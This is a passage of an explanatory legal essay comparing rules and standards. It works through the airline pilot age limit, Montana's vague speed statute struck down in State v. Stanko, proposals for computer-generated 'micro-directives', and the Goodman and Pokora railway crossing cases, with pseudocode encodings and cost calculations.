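Congress has since raised the limit to 65, in a law signed on 13 December 2007, according to the Federal Register (2009). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, had made the same change from 23 November 2006, according to AIN's *ICAO approves pilots over 60* (2006). The American law also added some individual checking. Airline pilots aged 60 or over must hold a first-class medical certificate that lasts only six months, according to a question-and-answer sheet from the FAA.

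The limit is still 65. Business Jet Traveler's *Does a Pilot's Age Matter?* (2026) reported in August that a bill before Congress, the Let Experienced Pilots Fly Act, would raise it to 67. Congress dropped a similar change from a 2024 aviation law. AFM.aero's *ICAO Rejects IATA Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age Beyond 65* (2025) reports that ICAO's member states rejected a request from the airlines' trade association for a limit of 67. In September 2026 the White House withdrew its nominee for ambassador to ICAO, Jeffrey Anderson. It gave no reason, according to airliners.de's *Pilotengewerkschaft bringt Trumps ICAO-Kandidaten Anderson zu Fall* (2026), but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) had opposed him, partly because it said he favoured a higher limit.

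Supporters of a higher limit mostly argue that 65 is over-inclusive. Plane & Pilot's *ICAO to Consider Raising Pilot Retirement Age* reports that the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, has called the retirement age "arbitrary". In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, a group of senators argued that pilots already undergo rigorous medical and technical tests, and that keeping the most experienced ones would reduce accidents. Airlines also say they are short of pilots.

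ALPA denies that there is a shortage. The union fought the age-60 rule for decades, but its *Do Not Raise the Pilot Retirement Age* defends 65, largely because it is the international limit. If the United States raised its limit alone, ICAO's limit would still keep pilots over 65 off most international routes. Airlines would have to retrain them for domestic flights, where they would displace junior colleagues, who would also need retraining. This argument supports a common limit but doesn't show that it should be 65. The states that voted against the change at ICAO also cited age-related health risks.

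Evidence about those risks is thin. American business aviation has no age limit, so Business Jet Traveler looked through accident reports from 1987 to 2023 for single-pilot business flights on which the pilot became incapacitated. It found 18, with pilots aged from 30 to 79, and no correlation with age. Five of the pilots were 68 or over, but the magazine acknowledged that nobody knows how many pilots of that age were flying, so their rate of incapacitation could be low or very high.

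### Making, learning and applying a law

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner had already analysed legal precision in terms of cost in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). On their approach, lawmakers should make the law more precise until further precision would cost society more than it saved. Diver loosely adapted their list of costs, grouping them into the costs of compliance, of over- and under-inclusiveness, of making rules and of applying them. The cost of making a rule includes getting people to agree on it, so he expected legislatures and other large bodies to favour wording like the risk standard. Their members can vote for "unreasonable" without agreeing where the line falls.

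Kaplow developed the analysis in 1992 by following a law through three stages: lawmakers make it, people decide how to act, and a court or official judges what they did. A rule costs more at the first stage because lawmakers have to investigate the subject and settle the answers in advance. It costs less at the other two because, under a standard, people who want to obey have to predict what a court will decide, and the court has to do the investigation that lawmakers avoided.

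Lawmakers pay for the investigation behind a rule once, but the savings recur each time someone consults or applies it. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. Kaplow gave the example of dry cleaners and garages, which all dispose of the same few fluids. It would be wasteful for each small business to commission its own study of the dangers, and for courts to repeat that study in every prosecution. But if hardly anyone uses a chemical, the government might spend years writing disposal rules that never apply to anybody.

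A large number of court cases is not by itself a reason to prefer a rule. Courts hear many negligence claims, but some arise from combinations of events that nobody would have expected, and a rule written for one of them would be useless for the next. A rule can also be valuable in a field with almost no court cases, if thousands of people follow it.

Kaplow's distinction between timing and detail changes how Diver's three wordings compare. The age limit and the medical table are both rules, since the regulator fixes their content in advance, but the table is far more detailed. To isolate the effect of timing, one would have to compare the table with a medical board that applied the risk standard by running the same tests and weighing them the same way. Both would ground the same pilots. They would differ only in who worked out which results were disqualifying and whether pilots could find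 out beforehand.

People who complain that rules are crude are often objecting to the rules' simplicity. A busy board that checked only a pilot's date of birth would be just as crude.

Detailed rules have drawbacks, though these may be smaller than they look. Kaplow described complicated rules on which roads lorries carrying hazardous substances may use. Most drivers never carry such substances and can ignore the rules. The drivers whose choice of road matters are the few who carry them regularly, and they will take the trouble to learn the rules.

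Courts can also supply the detail later, by building up precedents under a standard. Kaplow was sceptical of waiting for them, because until a court sets a precedent, people go without guidance and courts repeat the same inquiry. Delay makes sense if lawmakers will know more later, but a single lawsuit reveals only one set of facts, and lawmakers would usually learn more by commissioning a study at the start.

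### When a rule pays for itself

A simple sum shows how much frequency matters. Suppose that a rule costs $1,000,000 to design and $100 to apply to each case. A standard costs only $50,000 to draft, but each case needs a hearing that costs $5,000. After *n* cases, the totals are:

```
Rule:       1,000,000 +   100 × n
Standard:      50,000 + 5,000 × n
```

The rule costs $950,000 more at the start but saves $4,900 in each case, so it becomes cheaper overall at the 194th case ($950,000 / $4,900 ≈ 193.9).

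| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $1,008,000 | $450,000 |
| 194 | $1,019,400 | $1,020,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,100,000 | $5,050,000 |

At these invented prices, a rule would not have paid for itself with the 80 pilots whom the FAA expected to reach 60 by 1962. With 500 pilots a year, as in the early 1980s, it would have done so in less than five months. But the assumed design cost fits the medical table better than the age limit, because the FAA picked 60 without a million-dollar investigation. A rule that costs almost nothing to design can be cheaper from the first few cases.

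The calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes, which may cancel out a rule's savings. Suppose the rule wrongly grounds one more pilot in every 50 than the standard would, and each costs $250,000 to replace. That adds an average of $5,000 per case. The rule then costs $5,100 per case, compared with $5,000 for the standard, so it never becomes cheaper, however many pilots there are.

Change also makes rules more expensive. Korobkin pointed out that leaving out a safety device may be reasonable one year and unreasonable the next, once the device becomes cheaper. A standard that requires cost-justified precautions can stay as it is, but lawmakers have to revise a rule. If each revision costs another $1,000,000, recovering that cost takes about 205 more cases before the next revision.

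### Whether people learn the law before acting

So far the sum includes only the cases that officials decide. Kaplow's model also covers people who never come before an official. In the model, they choose whether learning the law is worth the expense.

A hypothetical garage has a barrel of used fluid, which it can pour down the drain for free or have collected for $600. Half of all such fluids are harmful, and a garage that pours away a harmful one always has to pay $1,000, which equals the damage. An owner who doesn't know whether the fluid is harmful will pour it away, because the expected cost is $500, less than the price of collection. An owner who knows will have the fluid collected if it is harmful and pour it away if it is not, at an average cost of $300, so knowing is worth $200.

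If a rule lists the harmful fluids and reading the list costs $50, the owner will read it. If the law only bans "hazardous" fluids and a reliable prediction costs $2,000 in laboratory and legal fees, the owner will guess, and harmful fluid will go down the drain. After the cost of reading it, the list leaves society better off by an average of $150 per barrel. With 10,000 garages and one barrel each, the gain is $1.5 million, which exceeds the extra $950,000 it costs to design a rule, even before counting any savings in court.

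Information about the law matters most to people with a moderate amount at stake. People with more or less at stake might not read even a list that is easy to consult. Kaplow noted that someone who gains very little from an activity may give it up, while someone who gains a great deal may go ahead and risk the penalty.

Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, set out what a legislature would need to know to apply this model. If nobody learns the law in advance, the legislature can compare the one-time cost of a rule with the cost of enforcing a standard after each accident. If everybody gets legal advice whichever form the law takes, it must add the cost of the advice. If people would look up a rule but not study a standard, as in the garage example, it must also estimate how much better they would behave under the rule. Real populations contain all three groups, so the legislature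 also needs to know their sizes.

### Limits of the model

Posner doubted that legislatures could estimate these costs. They would have to hold hearings and commission studies, after first deciding whether those were worth the money, which might take another study. A legislature that learned everything relevant would know enough to write the rule and would have no reason to leave the work to courts. He also observed that legislatures and courts generally copy earlier laws instead of calculating costs.

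His argument works better as a description of legislatures than as an objection to the model, because choosing between a rule and a standard can take much less knowledge than writing the rule. When nobody knew which medical tests predicted accidents, the FAA could still easily count the pilots approaching 60, and that count is most of the information the break-even calculation requires.

A different problem arises when only the regulated party knows what compliance would cost. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) considered a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold as protection against losses. Suppose extra capital at one bank is worth 10 to the public, and costs some banks 4 and others 15. The regulator can't tell which banks have low costs and must set the same requirement for all. Requiring the extra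 capital gains 6 at each low-cost bank and loses 5 at each high-cost one, so a regulator who writes a rule has to guess whether more than five banks in eleven have low costs, since only then is the requirement worthwhile.

Under a standard such as "take due care", the banks act first and the regulator can learn from what they do. If most of them hold little capital, holding more is probably expensive for them. But banks that misjudge the eventual requirement waste money or have to make expensive adjustments later. A single large bank can also exploit the standard by holding little capital even when more would be cheap, because it expects the regulator not to insist on a costly correction. In that case, the rule is better. So standards have an advantage that Kaplow's original model omits, but mainly where there are many small parties and mistakes are cheap to correct.

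Korobkin objected that the model assumes people are more rational than they are. He argued that biases in judgement may affect rules and standards differently. Self-serving bias could lead an ageing pilot to assume that any medical board would find his risk reasonable, so the risk standard might not persuade him to retire. Hindsight bias could lead a board that met after a near miss to think the danger had been obvious. Both mistakes are unlikely under an age limit.

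He also argued that the form of a law can change what people think they are entitled to, and therefore what they want. A pilot with a definite right to fly until 65 may value the last few years of work more than one whose career has always depended on a board's opinion. Laws also signal what a community approves of, and rules may do this better or worse than standards.

A regulator can, at least in principle, include the biases in the calculation as higher costs of error or lower rates of compliance. Changing preferences are harder to include, because if the choice between a rule and a standard alters how much pilots value their jobs, the regulator has no fixed value to use when comparing the two.

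Even without biases, standards are not always harder to learn than rules. Korobkin noted that a manufacturer required to follow trade practice may find that easier than mastering a complex rule. People in such trades already know what the standard requires, as if everyone knew that "unreasonable risk" meant "older than 60".

### What an encoding costs

To write a law as code, someone has to work out its tests before the first case arrives. Lawmakers have already done most of that work for the age limit, so the programmer only has to compare two dates. The programmer still has to make some small choices. Diver's version bars pilots "after" their sixtieth birthday, which would let them fly on the day itself, but the federal rule bars anyone who "has reached" the birthday. The current wording, as the FAA gives it, doesn't mention a time zone, so it is unclear when a pilot who turns 65 over the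 Pacific has to stop.

The age limit Congress set is over-inclusive because it grounds healthy pilots, and a faithful encoding will ground them too. If the programmer let fit 66-year-olds keep flying, the program would serve the limit's purpose better but misstate the law, which only Congress can change.

The risk standard is more expensive to encode. Before a program can apply it without human help, someone must decide which combinations of age, health and experience make a risk unreasonable, a decision the regulator postponed by choosing a standard. A programmer with a large budget might produce the medical table, and one with a small budget might settle for the age limit. Either way, the programmer has replaced the standard with a rule and introduced over- and under-inclusiveness that the regulator never chose. The program could instead refer cases to a medical board, which would preserve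 the standard. But the board's hearing accounts for most of the $5,000 per case, so the program would save very little.

Code is most useful for the medical table, whose main weakness is accessibility. A doctor could enter a pilot's results and get the answer without searching through pages of combinations. (Montana's speed limit will help to test whether, with computers, such detailed laws generally take little work.) Every copy of the program would also give the same answer for the same results, so the program would get full marks on Diver's measure of transparency, even if the table grounded the wrong pilots. The problem that the National Institute on Aging's panel faced in 1981 was that no known test was accurate enough to go in the table, and faster computers would not have solved it.

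## Montana's speed limit: from a reasonable speed to a number

Diver's three wordings were imaginary, but Montana has tried both a standard and a number on the same roads. Its "basic rule" of 1955, which was a standard despite the name, required drivers to go no faster than was reasonable. From the 1970s a national speed limit applied alongside it. The Deseret News reported that Congress's repeal of that limit in December 1995 left Montana the only state with no numerical daytime limit for cars. Three years later the state's Supreme Court struck down the standard because it did not let drivers know how fast was too fast, and the legislature replaced it with numerical limits.

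### The ticket

At about eight o'clock on a Sunday morning in March 1996, Rudy Stanko overtook a highway patrol car on a nearly empty road in rural Montana. The officer, Kenneth Breidenbach, followed him for about eight miles, clocked him at a steady 85 miles an hour and gave him a ticket. Stanko was driving a nearly new Camaro, a sports car with suspension designed for high speeds. He was 50 by the time of his trial, drove about 50,000 miles a year and testified that he had never had an accident. He said that knowing the officer was behind him had made him extra careful.

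The statute allowed a speed no greater than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", and it listed six things to take into account. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) records some evidence on most of them:

| Factor in the statute | Evidence about Stanko's drive |
|---|---|
| "amount and character of traffic" | A couple of oncoming vehicles in eight miles |
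| "condition of brakes" | Stanko called them perfect; the officer apparently did not inspect them |
| "weight of vehicle" | The officer apparently noted nothing about it |
| "grade and width of highway" | Hilly and narrow, with no shoulders |
| "condition of surface" | Bare and dry, with an occasional frost heave |
| "freedom of obstruction to the view ahead" | Hills and curves hid parts of the road, but the officer never lost sight of the car from 249 to 374 feet behind |

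Breidenbach thought 85 was unreasonable on that road. He did not say what speed would have been reasonable, and he found no fault with Stanko's driving apart from the speed. A jury in the local justice court convicted Stanko, and when he appealed to the district court, a second jury did too.

The legislature also set numerical limits in the same section. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) limited drivers to 25 miles an hour in urban districts and, at night, to 65 on completed interstates and 55 elsewhere. It defined night as starting half an hour after sunset and ending half an hour before sunrise, so a program could have determined when the night limits applied. Only the daytime limit outside urban districts depended on what was reasonable.

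### Void for vagueness

American courts can strike down a criminal statute as too vague because punishing someone under it would deny them due process of law. The doctrine mainly aims to ensure that people of ordinary intelligence can tell what the law forbids, and that police, prosecutors and juries are not free to enforce it according to their own preferences. Stanko argued that the basic rule failed on both counts.

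The state replied that the statute was clear enough. It also argued that Stanko could not challenge the law on the ground that it might be unclear when applied to someone else, because it plainly covered his own conduct. In Hart's terms, the state was arguing that driving 85 miles an hour on that road fell within the core of the rule, even if other cases fell in its penumbra.

Four of the seven justices disagreed. They held that Stanko had a right to object because the law did not clearly prohibit driving a new car in excellent condition at 85 on a clear day, on a dry rural road with no significant traffic. Justice Terry Trieweiler's opinion relied heavily on what the attorney general had told the court. The attorney general could not give a number when asked what speed would have been reasonable where Stanko was stopped. He confirmed that the patrol's roughly 190 officers on the road had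 no specific guidelines telling them when a speed became unlawful. When a justice asked what speed was certain to be legal for a new car on a clear, dry interstate with light traffic, he answered, "it depends".

The majority also objected that the statute listed factors without specifying how much weight each carried or which should take priority. The court in *Tunkl* left the same gap in its six factors. On Highway 200 the empty road and the good car favoured Stanko, while the hills and the narrow lanes did not. The majority thought that working out a reasonable speed would require calculating sight and stopping distances, which is a job for highway engineers.

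Chief Justice Turnage, dissenting, answered that Montana's drivers had apparently understood the statute for 43 years. The federal limit had supplied a number for about half of that time, which weakens this evidence. Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, accepted the state's argument about standing. He pointed to the steep hills, the sharp curves and the access roads that ranchers used to take hay to their cattle. The officer had testified that at 85 mph Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill.

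Regnier was probably right on this point. Even if a driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and then slows by 15 miles an hour each second, stopping from 85 takes about 540 feet. The majority was satisfied only that Stanko could see at least 249 to 374 feet ahead. But nobody appears to have measured how far he could see at each crest, and the attorney general's answers would have been just as unhelpful to a driver on a flatter road.

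The court declared the speed clause void on its face, so the state could not prosecute anyone under it, even for driving at 150 mph. The court held only that the state could not punish people "for speed alone" without telling them which speed was unlawful. It left other laws in place, including those on reckless and careless driving. The next day, in a second *State v. Stanko* (1998), the court upheld Stanko's convictions on two counts of reckless driving.

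Constitutional vagueness is therefore narrower than ordinary vagueness. "Reckless" has no sharp boundary either, but a criminal law can have unclear borderline cases and still give most people fair warning. The majority objected that the basic rule gave careful drivers almost no warning, because it made an otherwise blameless drive criminal at a speed that nobody would specify.

### Six inputs and no formula

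A programmer who tries to encode the basic rule runs into the same difficulty:

```
INPUTS   traffic, brakes, weight, grade and width,
         surface, view ahead

reasonable speed = ?

IF    the car's speed is greater than the reasonable speed
THEN  the driver has broken the basic rule
ELSE  the driver has not broken the basic rule
```

The statute lists the factors and requires the driver's speed to be compared with a limit, but it doesn't say how to calculate that limit from the factors. Suppose two programmers both start from 100 miles an hour and subtract something for each difficulty. The first takes off 10 for the narrow road, 10 for the hills and curves and 5 for the frost heaves, which gives a limit of 75. The second takes off 5, 5 and nothing, which gives 90. Both have considered every factor the legislature listed, yet Stanko is guilty under the first program and innocent under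 the second. Subtraction may also be the wrong method, because worn brakes matter more on a steep hill than on a flat road, so the factors may need to multiply one another.

The engineers' calculation also depends on legal choices, although it looks more objective. A programmer could require every driver to be able to stop within the distance they can see, and assume that distance is 374 feet. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, the limit is 68 mph. If the programmer allows 2.5 seconds for a slower driver to react, and assumes braking half as hard, the limit falls to 46 mph. The physics of stopping distance can't determine whether the law should protect people from drivers who react and brake slowly or only from average ones. The programmer would also be adding the requirement to stop within the visible distance, since the legislature listed the view ahead as a factor to consider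 without making it decisive.

A faithful encoding would gather the six inputs and then refer the question to a jury. That would help with the paperwork after an arrest, but it would be useless to Stanko while he was driving, because the jury would decide only afterward.

### The numbers

On the day of the ruling, the attorney general proposed limits of 75 miles an hour on interstates and, on two-lane roads, 70 by day and 65 by night. According to an Associated Press report in the Deseret News, those limits took effect on 28 May 1999, at least on most two-lane roads.

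The evidence for numeric limits was mixed. The legislature rejected a speed limit in 1997, and that year ended with the most road deaths since the early 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* gives 215 deaths for 1995, 198 for 1996, 261 for 1997 and at least 223 for 1998. Deaths fell in 1996, the first full year without a federal limit, and rose in 1997. The article also mentions a Montana State University study that found no major correlation between rising speeds and deaths or accident rates. But any published limit would have cured the defect the court found, even if it was not the best number.

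The limits have since changed. Those in Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) can be encoded like this:

```
IF       the road is an interstate in an urbanized
         area of 50,000 people or more             THEN limit = 65
ELSE IF  the road is any other interstate          THEN limit = 80
ELSE IF  the road is in an urban district          THEN limit = 25
ELSE IF  it is daytime                             THEN limit = 70
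ELSE                                                    limit = 65

IF    the road has two lanes
AND   the car is overtaking in a designated passing zone
THEN  limit = limit + 10
```

This is nearly as simple as the airline pilots' age limit, though the order of the lines matters. A city street is in an urban district, where the limit is 25, but read literally it is also one of the "other" public highways, where the limit is 70. Any reader can see that the limit should be 25, but the programmer has to put that line first. The program also needs a map of the places where the state's transportation commission or a local authority has set a different limit.

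Cars can already use such maps. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, describes devices that read speed limit signs or look up the limit by satellite position, and warn the driver or make the accelerator harder to press. Land Line's *Lawmakers bet on tech to put the brakes on dangerous driving* (2025) reports that state lawmakers are turning to a stricter kind that prevents aggressive drivers from exceeding the posted limit by more than 5 miles an hour. On a Montana road with a limit of 70, such a device would hold the car to 75, although the law allows 80 for overtaking. To allow for this, the device would need the last three lines of the program as well as the number on the sign.

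Montana also kept the older duty. Below the maximum, drivers must still go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, taking into account traffic, visibility, weather and road conditions. Brakes and vehicle weight have gone from the list, but the remaining factors are no better weighted than before. A complete encoding therefore ends with an undefined condition:

```
IF       the car's speed is greater than the limit
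THEN     the driver has broken the limit
ELSE IF  the car's speed is greater than is reasonable and prudent
THEN     the driver has broken the duty to slow down
ELSE     the driver has broken neither
```

The reasoning in *Stanko* could also be used against this duty, since a driver doing 60 in thin fog still has no number to go by. But this duty is easier to defend than the old one, because the numeric limit now covers the fastest drivers and the duty matters only when conditions call for a lower speed. The legislature evidently thought that a limit of 70 was not enough on an icy road. The numeric limit alone is under-inclusive, so the standard covers speeds that are within the limit but still unsafe.

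### A limit for this driver, now

Casey and Niblett proposed a way to avoid choosing between the two. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), these two law professors predicted a new form of law, the "micro-directive", that would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. Applied to Montana, it would work in four steps:

1. Lawmakers enact a goal, such as a particular balance between safety and travel time.
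2. A computer uses data on past driving to turn the goal into a catalogue of simple commands, one for every combination of circumstances.
3. Sensors report the circumstances of a particular car, and the computer selects the command that fits them.
4. The dashboard displays the command, perhaps "72", before the driver has to act on it.

Their later essay, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019), compares this with traffic control at junctions. A yield sign is a standard and a stop sign is a clumsy rule. A smart traffic light takes in a lot of traffic data but shows the driver only red or green.

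The limit could also vary by driver. Omri Ben-Shahar, who has written a book in favour of personalized law, asks in Big Brains' *Could personalizing laws make society more just?* why one size should fit all for speed limits when it does not for shoes. A system with access to Stanko's record might set him a higher limit than a teenager in the same car. The six factors in the old Montana list concern the traffic, the car and the road, but not the driver.

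The first step is the hardest. Casey and Niblett pointed out that a system told only to minimise accidents would set the limit at zero. Lawmakers would have to state every aim, including speed of travel, fuel and pollution, and give each an exact weight. An invented formula shows how much depends on the weights. Let *v* be the speed in miles an hour, and count only travel time and accidents:

```
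cost per mile in dollars = 20 / v  +  w × 0.00001 × v²
```

The first part is the driver's time, valued at $20 an hour. The second is the expected harm from accidents, which grows with the square of the speed, multiplied by *w*, the weight that lawmakers give to that harm. The cost is lowest when *v* equals 100 divided by the cube root of *w*:

| Weight on accidents (*w*) | Speed limit | Stanko at 85 |
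|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Lawful |
| 2 | 79 | Unlawful |
| 4 | 63 | Unlawful |

If accident records show that driving on ice causes eight times as much harm as driving on a dry road at the same speed, each limit in the table halves. Better data would improve that estimate of eight, but it could not determine whether *w* should be 1 or 4, because *w* expresses how much lost time safety is worth. If time is worth nothing, the optimal speed is zero, as Casey and Niblett warned.

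Montana's legislature never chose a value for *w*, so its six factors are a good example of Hart's indeterminacy of aim. Casey and Niblett accepted that lawmakers would have to choose one. Legislators can ordinarily conceal such value judgements or leave them to judges, and Casey and Niblett expected the need to agree on a law's purpose to be the biggest obstacle to their proposal.

Klass, in *Tailoring ex Machina*, doubts that legislators could do it even if they agreed. Replying to Ben-Shahar and his co-author Ariel Porat, Klass argues that people revise their goals as they see what pursuing them involves, rather than settling the goals first and then looking for the means. Legislators who chose a *w* of 4 might change their minds on seeing a limit of 63 on an empty prairie road. They could run the program, check the limits it produced and adjust the weight before enacting it, which answers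 part of the objection but does not help with circumstances that nobody thought to test. Eidenmueller (2021), in *Why Personalized Law?*, objects to adding up welfare in this way at all, and would rather see governments control the personalization that powerful companies already practise.

### Predicting the jury instead

Lawmakers who cannot agree on how much weight to give each factor could instead have a computer study past decisions and predict what a court would call reasonable. John McGinnis suggested this for Montana in *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, published in Law & Liberty. An app would combine earlier rulings with readings of the road, the weather and the time of day, and show drivers the warning that the Montana court found missing.

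The rulings would be a poor source of numerical limits. A conviction at 85 shows only that a jury put the limit on that road somewhere below 85. The juries who convicted Stanko did not have to name a speed, and the records would contain little about drivers whom officers chose not to stop. Six factors with only five possible readings each give 15,625 combinations, and most would have no cases.

Casey and Niblett listed four problems of their own. The method does not suit a law whose purpose changes over time. It copies any bias that past judges shared. It leaves courts with few or no new cases, so the law stops developing. It also cannot handle situations that courts have rarely considered. They also asked what a program should do if it found that 60% of judges would hold someone liable. Treating that person as liable turns a probable result into a certain one, while ordering them to pay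 60% of the damages would dramatically change legal doctrine. The second option hardly makes sense in a speeding case, because a court must find the driver either guilty or not guilty.

A forecast also has no legal authority. If the app showed 80 and a jury later decided that 70 was the highest reasonable speed, a driver doing 80 would have broken the law. The legislature could prevent this by making the displayed number binding, but the number would then be the law rather than a prediction of it.

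### Would it have satisfied the court?

A binding speed limit shown on the dashboard would have resolved the Montana court's first two complaints, because every driver would know the limit and all 190 officers would enforce the same one. The third complaint was that the legislature had left the basic policy of "how fast is too fast" to police, judges and juries. A micro-directive resolves that complaint only if the legislature sets the weights itself. If it enacts a vague goal and lets a contractor choose *w*, it has delegated the policy to the contractor instead.

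In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) raises this objection against a more ambitious programme. In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie look forward to a legal order in which practically any question has an immediate and just answer. Markou replies that discretion in such an order would move into the choice of data, relevant features and thresholds and the handling of exceptions, where ordinary people would find it harder to see and challenge. The two programmers who encoded the basic rule exercised this kind of discretion when they picked their deductions. Casey and Niblett were aware of the danger, and wanted governments either to provide the systems or to regulate private suppliers. They also wanted the objective, the data and the results open to inspection.

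The deeper disagreement is about whether legal uncertainty is only a drawback. Markou thinks it also allows the law to change, and cites Reuben Binns's observation that a new precedent can overrule old ones, while a new data point is merely added to the others. *Stanko* is an example. Two juries had convicted Stanko under a statute that courts had enforced for decades, so a system trained on the verdicts would probably have predicted that he would lose. Instead, one judgment ended the offence immediately. Programmers could have updated the system the next morning, but only after a court had changed the law.

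Markou concludes that a system of instant answers would no longer be law. That seems too strong for a speed limit. Drivers already obey traffic lights that respond to sensors, and a variable limit is still law if the legislature authorises it and a court can hear a challenge to it. The conclusion is more convincing where legislators cannot agree on a purpose. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* predicts that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail, just as attempts to replace every standard with a rule have failed. Montana's current statute fits that pattern because it keeps a standard as well as a numerical limit.

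A micro-directive is closer to Diver's medical table than to a new form of law, because someone fixes its content before the driver acts. Computers would make the answer easy to look up in both. But a doctor measures a pilot's blood pressure once per examination, while a car would have to measure the view ahead on Highway 200 continuously, because it changes every few seconds. Lawmakers would also still have to decide what each entry should be, or at least choose the weights that generate it.

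Under the old standard, a jury could have excused a driver for an emergency, even though emergencies were not among the six factors. Casey and Niblett wanted to minimize human intervention where predictability matters most, so lawmakers who wanted to keep that leniency would also have to provide for it when they enacted the system.

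## Reasonable care at a railway crossing

Montana's legislature wrote numerical speed limits after a court struck down its old standard. Judges sometimes make the same kind of change by ruling that a general duty to be careful always requires one particular act. The US Supreme Court did so in 1927 for drivers approaching a railway line, and retreated from that rule seven years later.

The law required reasonable care. People who fail to take it are negligent and may have to compensate anyone they injure. In both cases a train had hit a truck, and the railway argued that the driver had himself been negligent, which, if proven, would have defeated the whole claim at the time. Juries normally decided whether someone had taken reasonable care, and a judge could decide instead only if the evidence allowed a single answer.

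### Stop, get out and look

Nathan Goodman was driving east over a crossing he knew well, in daylight, when a train going at least 60 miles an hour killed him. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *B. & O. R. R. v. Goodman* (1927), he had slowed to 5 or 6 miles an hour about 40 feet before the crossing. A railway building stood 243 feet up the line, and his widow argued that he had no practical view past it until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. Her lawyers subtracted the engine's overhang and the distance from Goodman's seat to the front of his truck, and calculated that he had a second and a half to act. A jury found for her, and an appeal court agreed.

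The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought Goodman was clearly responsible for his own death, because a driver knows that the train will not stop for him. Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near "must stop and get out of his vehicle", although stopping to look would usually be enough. If Goodman faced an emergency in the last few feet, it was his own fault for not slowing down or stopping earlier. Holmes accepted that juries generally decide what care is due, but he wrote that a clear standard of conduct "should be laid down once for all by the Courts".

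The widow's lawyers had told the Court that no fixed standard could cover every daylight accident at a crossing. Holmes supplied something close to one:

```
IF    the driver cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near
AND   the driver does not stop and get out to look
THEN  the driver is negligent
```

This rule is less precise than a speed limit, because someone still has to decide whether the driver could have been sure from his seat. But whether he got out is a simple fact. A driver who stayed in his seat when his view was blocked would lose his case without a jury considering how careful he had been.

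### When getting out is no help

The Court had to reconsider the rule in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* (1934). John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, went to load his truck at a depot, found a queue and set off for another depot across the tracks. He had to cross a siding, then the main line, then two more sidings. He stopped before crossing and looked north from 10 or 15 feet short of the siding, but a string of parked box cars blocked his view. He listened and heard no bell or whistle. He drove on, still listening, and a passenger train travelling at 25 to 30 miles an hour hit him on the main line. The trial judge ordered a verdict for the railway, and the appeal court upheld it, relying on *Goodman*.

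Eight feet separated the siding from the main line, and the box cars and the locomotive overhung that gap. Pokora sat perhaps five feet behind the front of his truck. By the time he could see past the box cars, the truck may already have been in the train's path. The railway calculated that he would have glimpsed 130 or 140 feet of track slightly earlier. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that seeing that much track would not have protected him if the train was then 150 feet away. At 30 miles an hour, it would have covered that distance in less than three and a half seconds.

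Cardozo then asked what Pokora would have gained by getting out. Near a bend, a driver can see no further on foot than from his seat. On a straight line, a train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so it can appear while the driver is walking back. Pokora also had nowhere good to leave the truck. If he left it on the siding, the box cars might roll into it. If he left it at the kerb, he would have further to walk, and what he had seen would be out of date by the time he got back. Cardozo thought a driver might sometimes be safer driving on with all his senses alert.

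The silence was also some evidence that the line was clear. Illinois required trains to sound a bell or whistle continuously from 80 rods (a quarter of a mile) before a crossing. A train travelling at 30 miles an hour and obeying this law would have given Pokora half a minute's warning.

The Court held that a jury should have decided whether Pokora had been careful, and it sent the case back. Cardozo accepted that judges may sometimes make prudent conduct a rule of law, but only where departing from it is so clearly negligent that reasonable people could not disagree. He also thought such rules should be based on how people ordinarily behave, and hardly anyone gets out of a vehicle to inspect a railway line.

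Cardozo still thought the result in *Goodman* was right, because the train had been plainly visible for the last 18 feet. By his widow's figures, Goodman had less than 12 feet. A truck doing 5 or 6 miles an hour needs about 12 to 15 feet to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as for Stanko's car in Montana. Goodman could therefore have stopped in time by Cardozo's figure but not by his widow's. It seems odd to call his negligence plain when it may have depended on six feet of visibility, and when a jury and an appeal court had found for his widow.

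Cardozo showed that drivers should not have a duty to get out, but not that crossings are unsuitable for rules. Some state courts followed what he called the Pennsylvania rule, under which every driver must stop, look and listen, however clear the crossing. Most let the jury decide whether a driver should have stopped. Stopping takes a few seconds, and a program could check for it in a record of the truck's speed. A duty to stop would not have settled Pokora's case, though, because he did stop and the dispute was over whether he should have done more.

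*Goodman* also supports Kaplow's warning that a court sees only one set of facts in a lawsuit. Holmes had evidence about a single crossing, on a straight line with one building blocking the view, but his rule also covered crossings with bends or parked wagons.

In 1934, a programmer who had encoded *Goodman* in 1930 would have had to replace the line about getting out of the vehicle with a prompt for a jury to decide whether the driver had been reasonable.

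### The barge and the formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York, Judge Learned Hand used a formula to try to explain what such a jury weighs. It is the best-known attempt to express reasonable care mathematically.

In January 1944, a tug was moving barges in New York harbour. A deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted the lines that held six barges to a pier, but did it badly, and all six drifted off. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. She sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her bargee, or attendant, had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose. The court had to decide whether her owner had been negligent in leaving her unattended and would therefore bear part of the loss.

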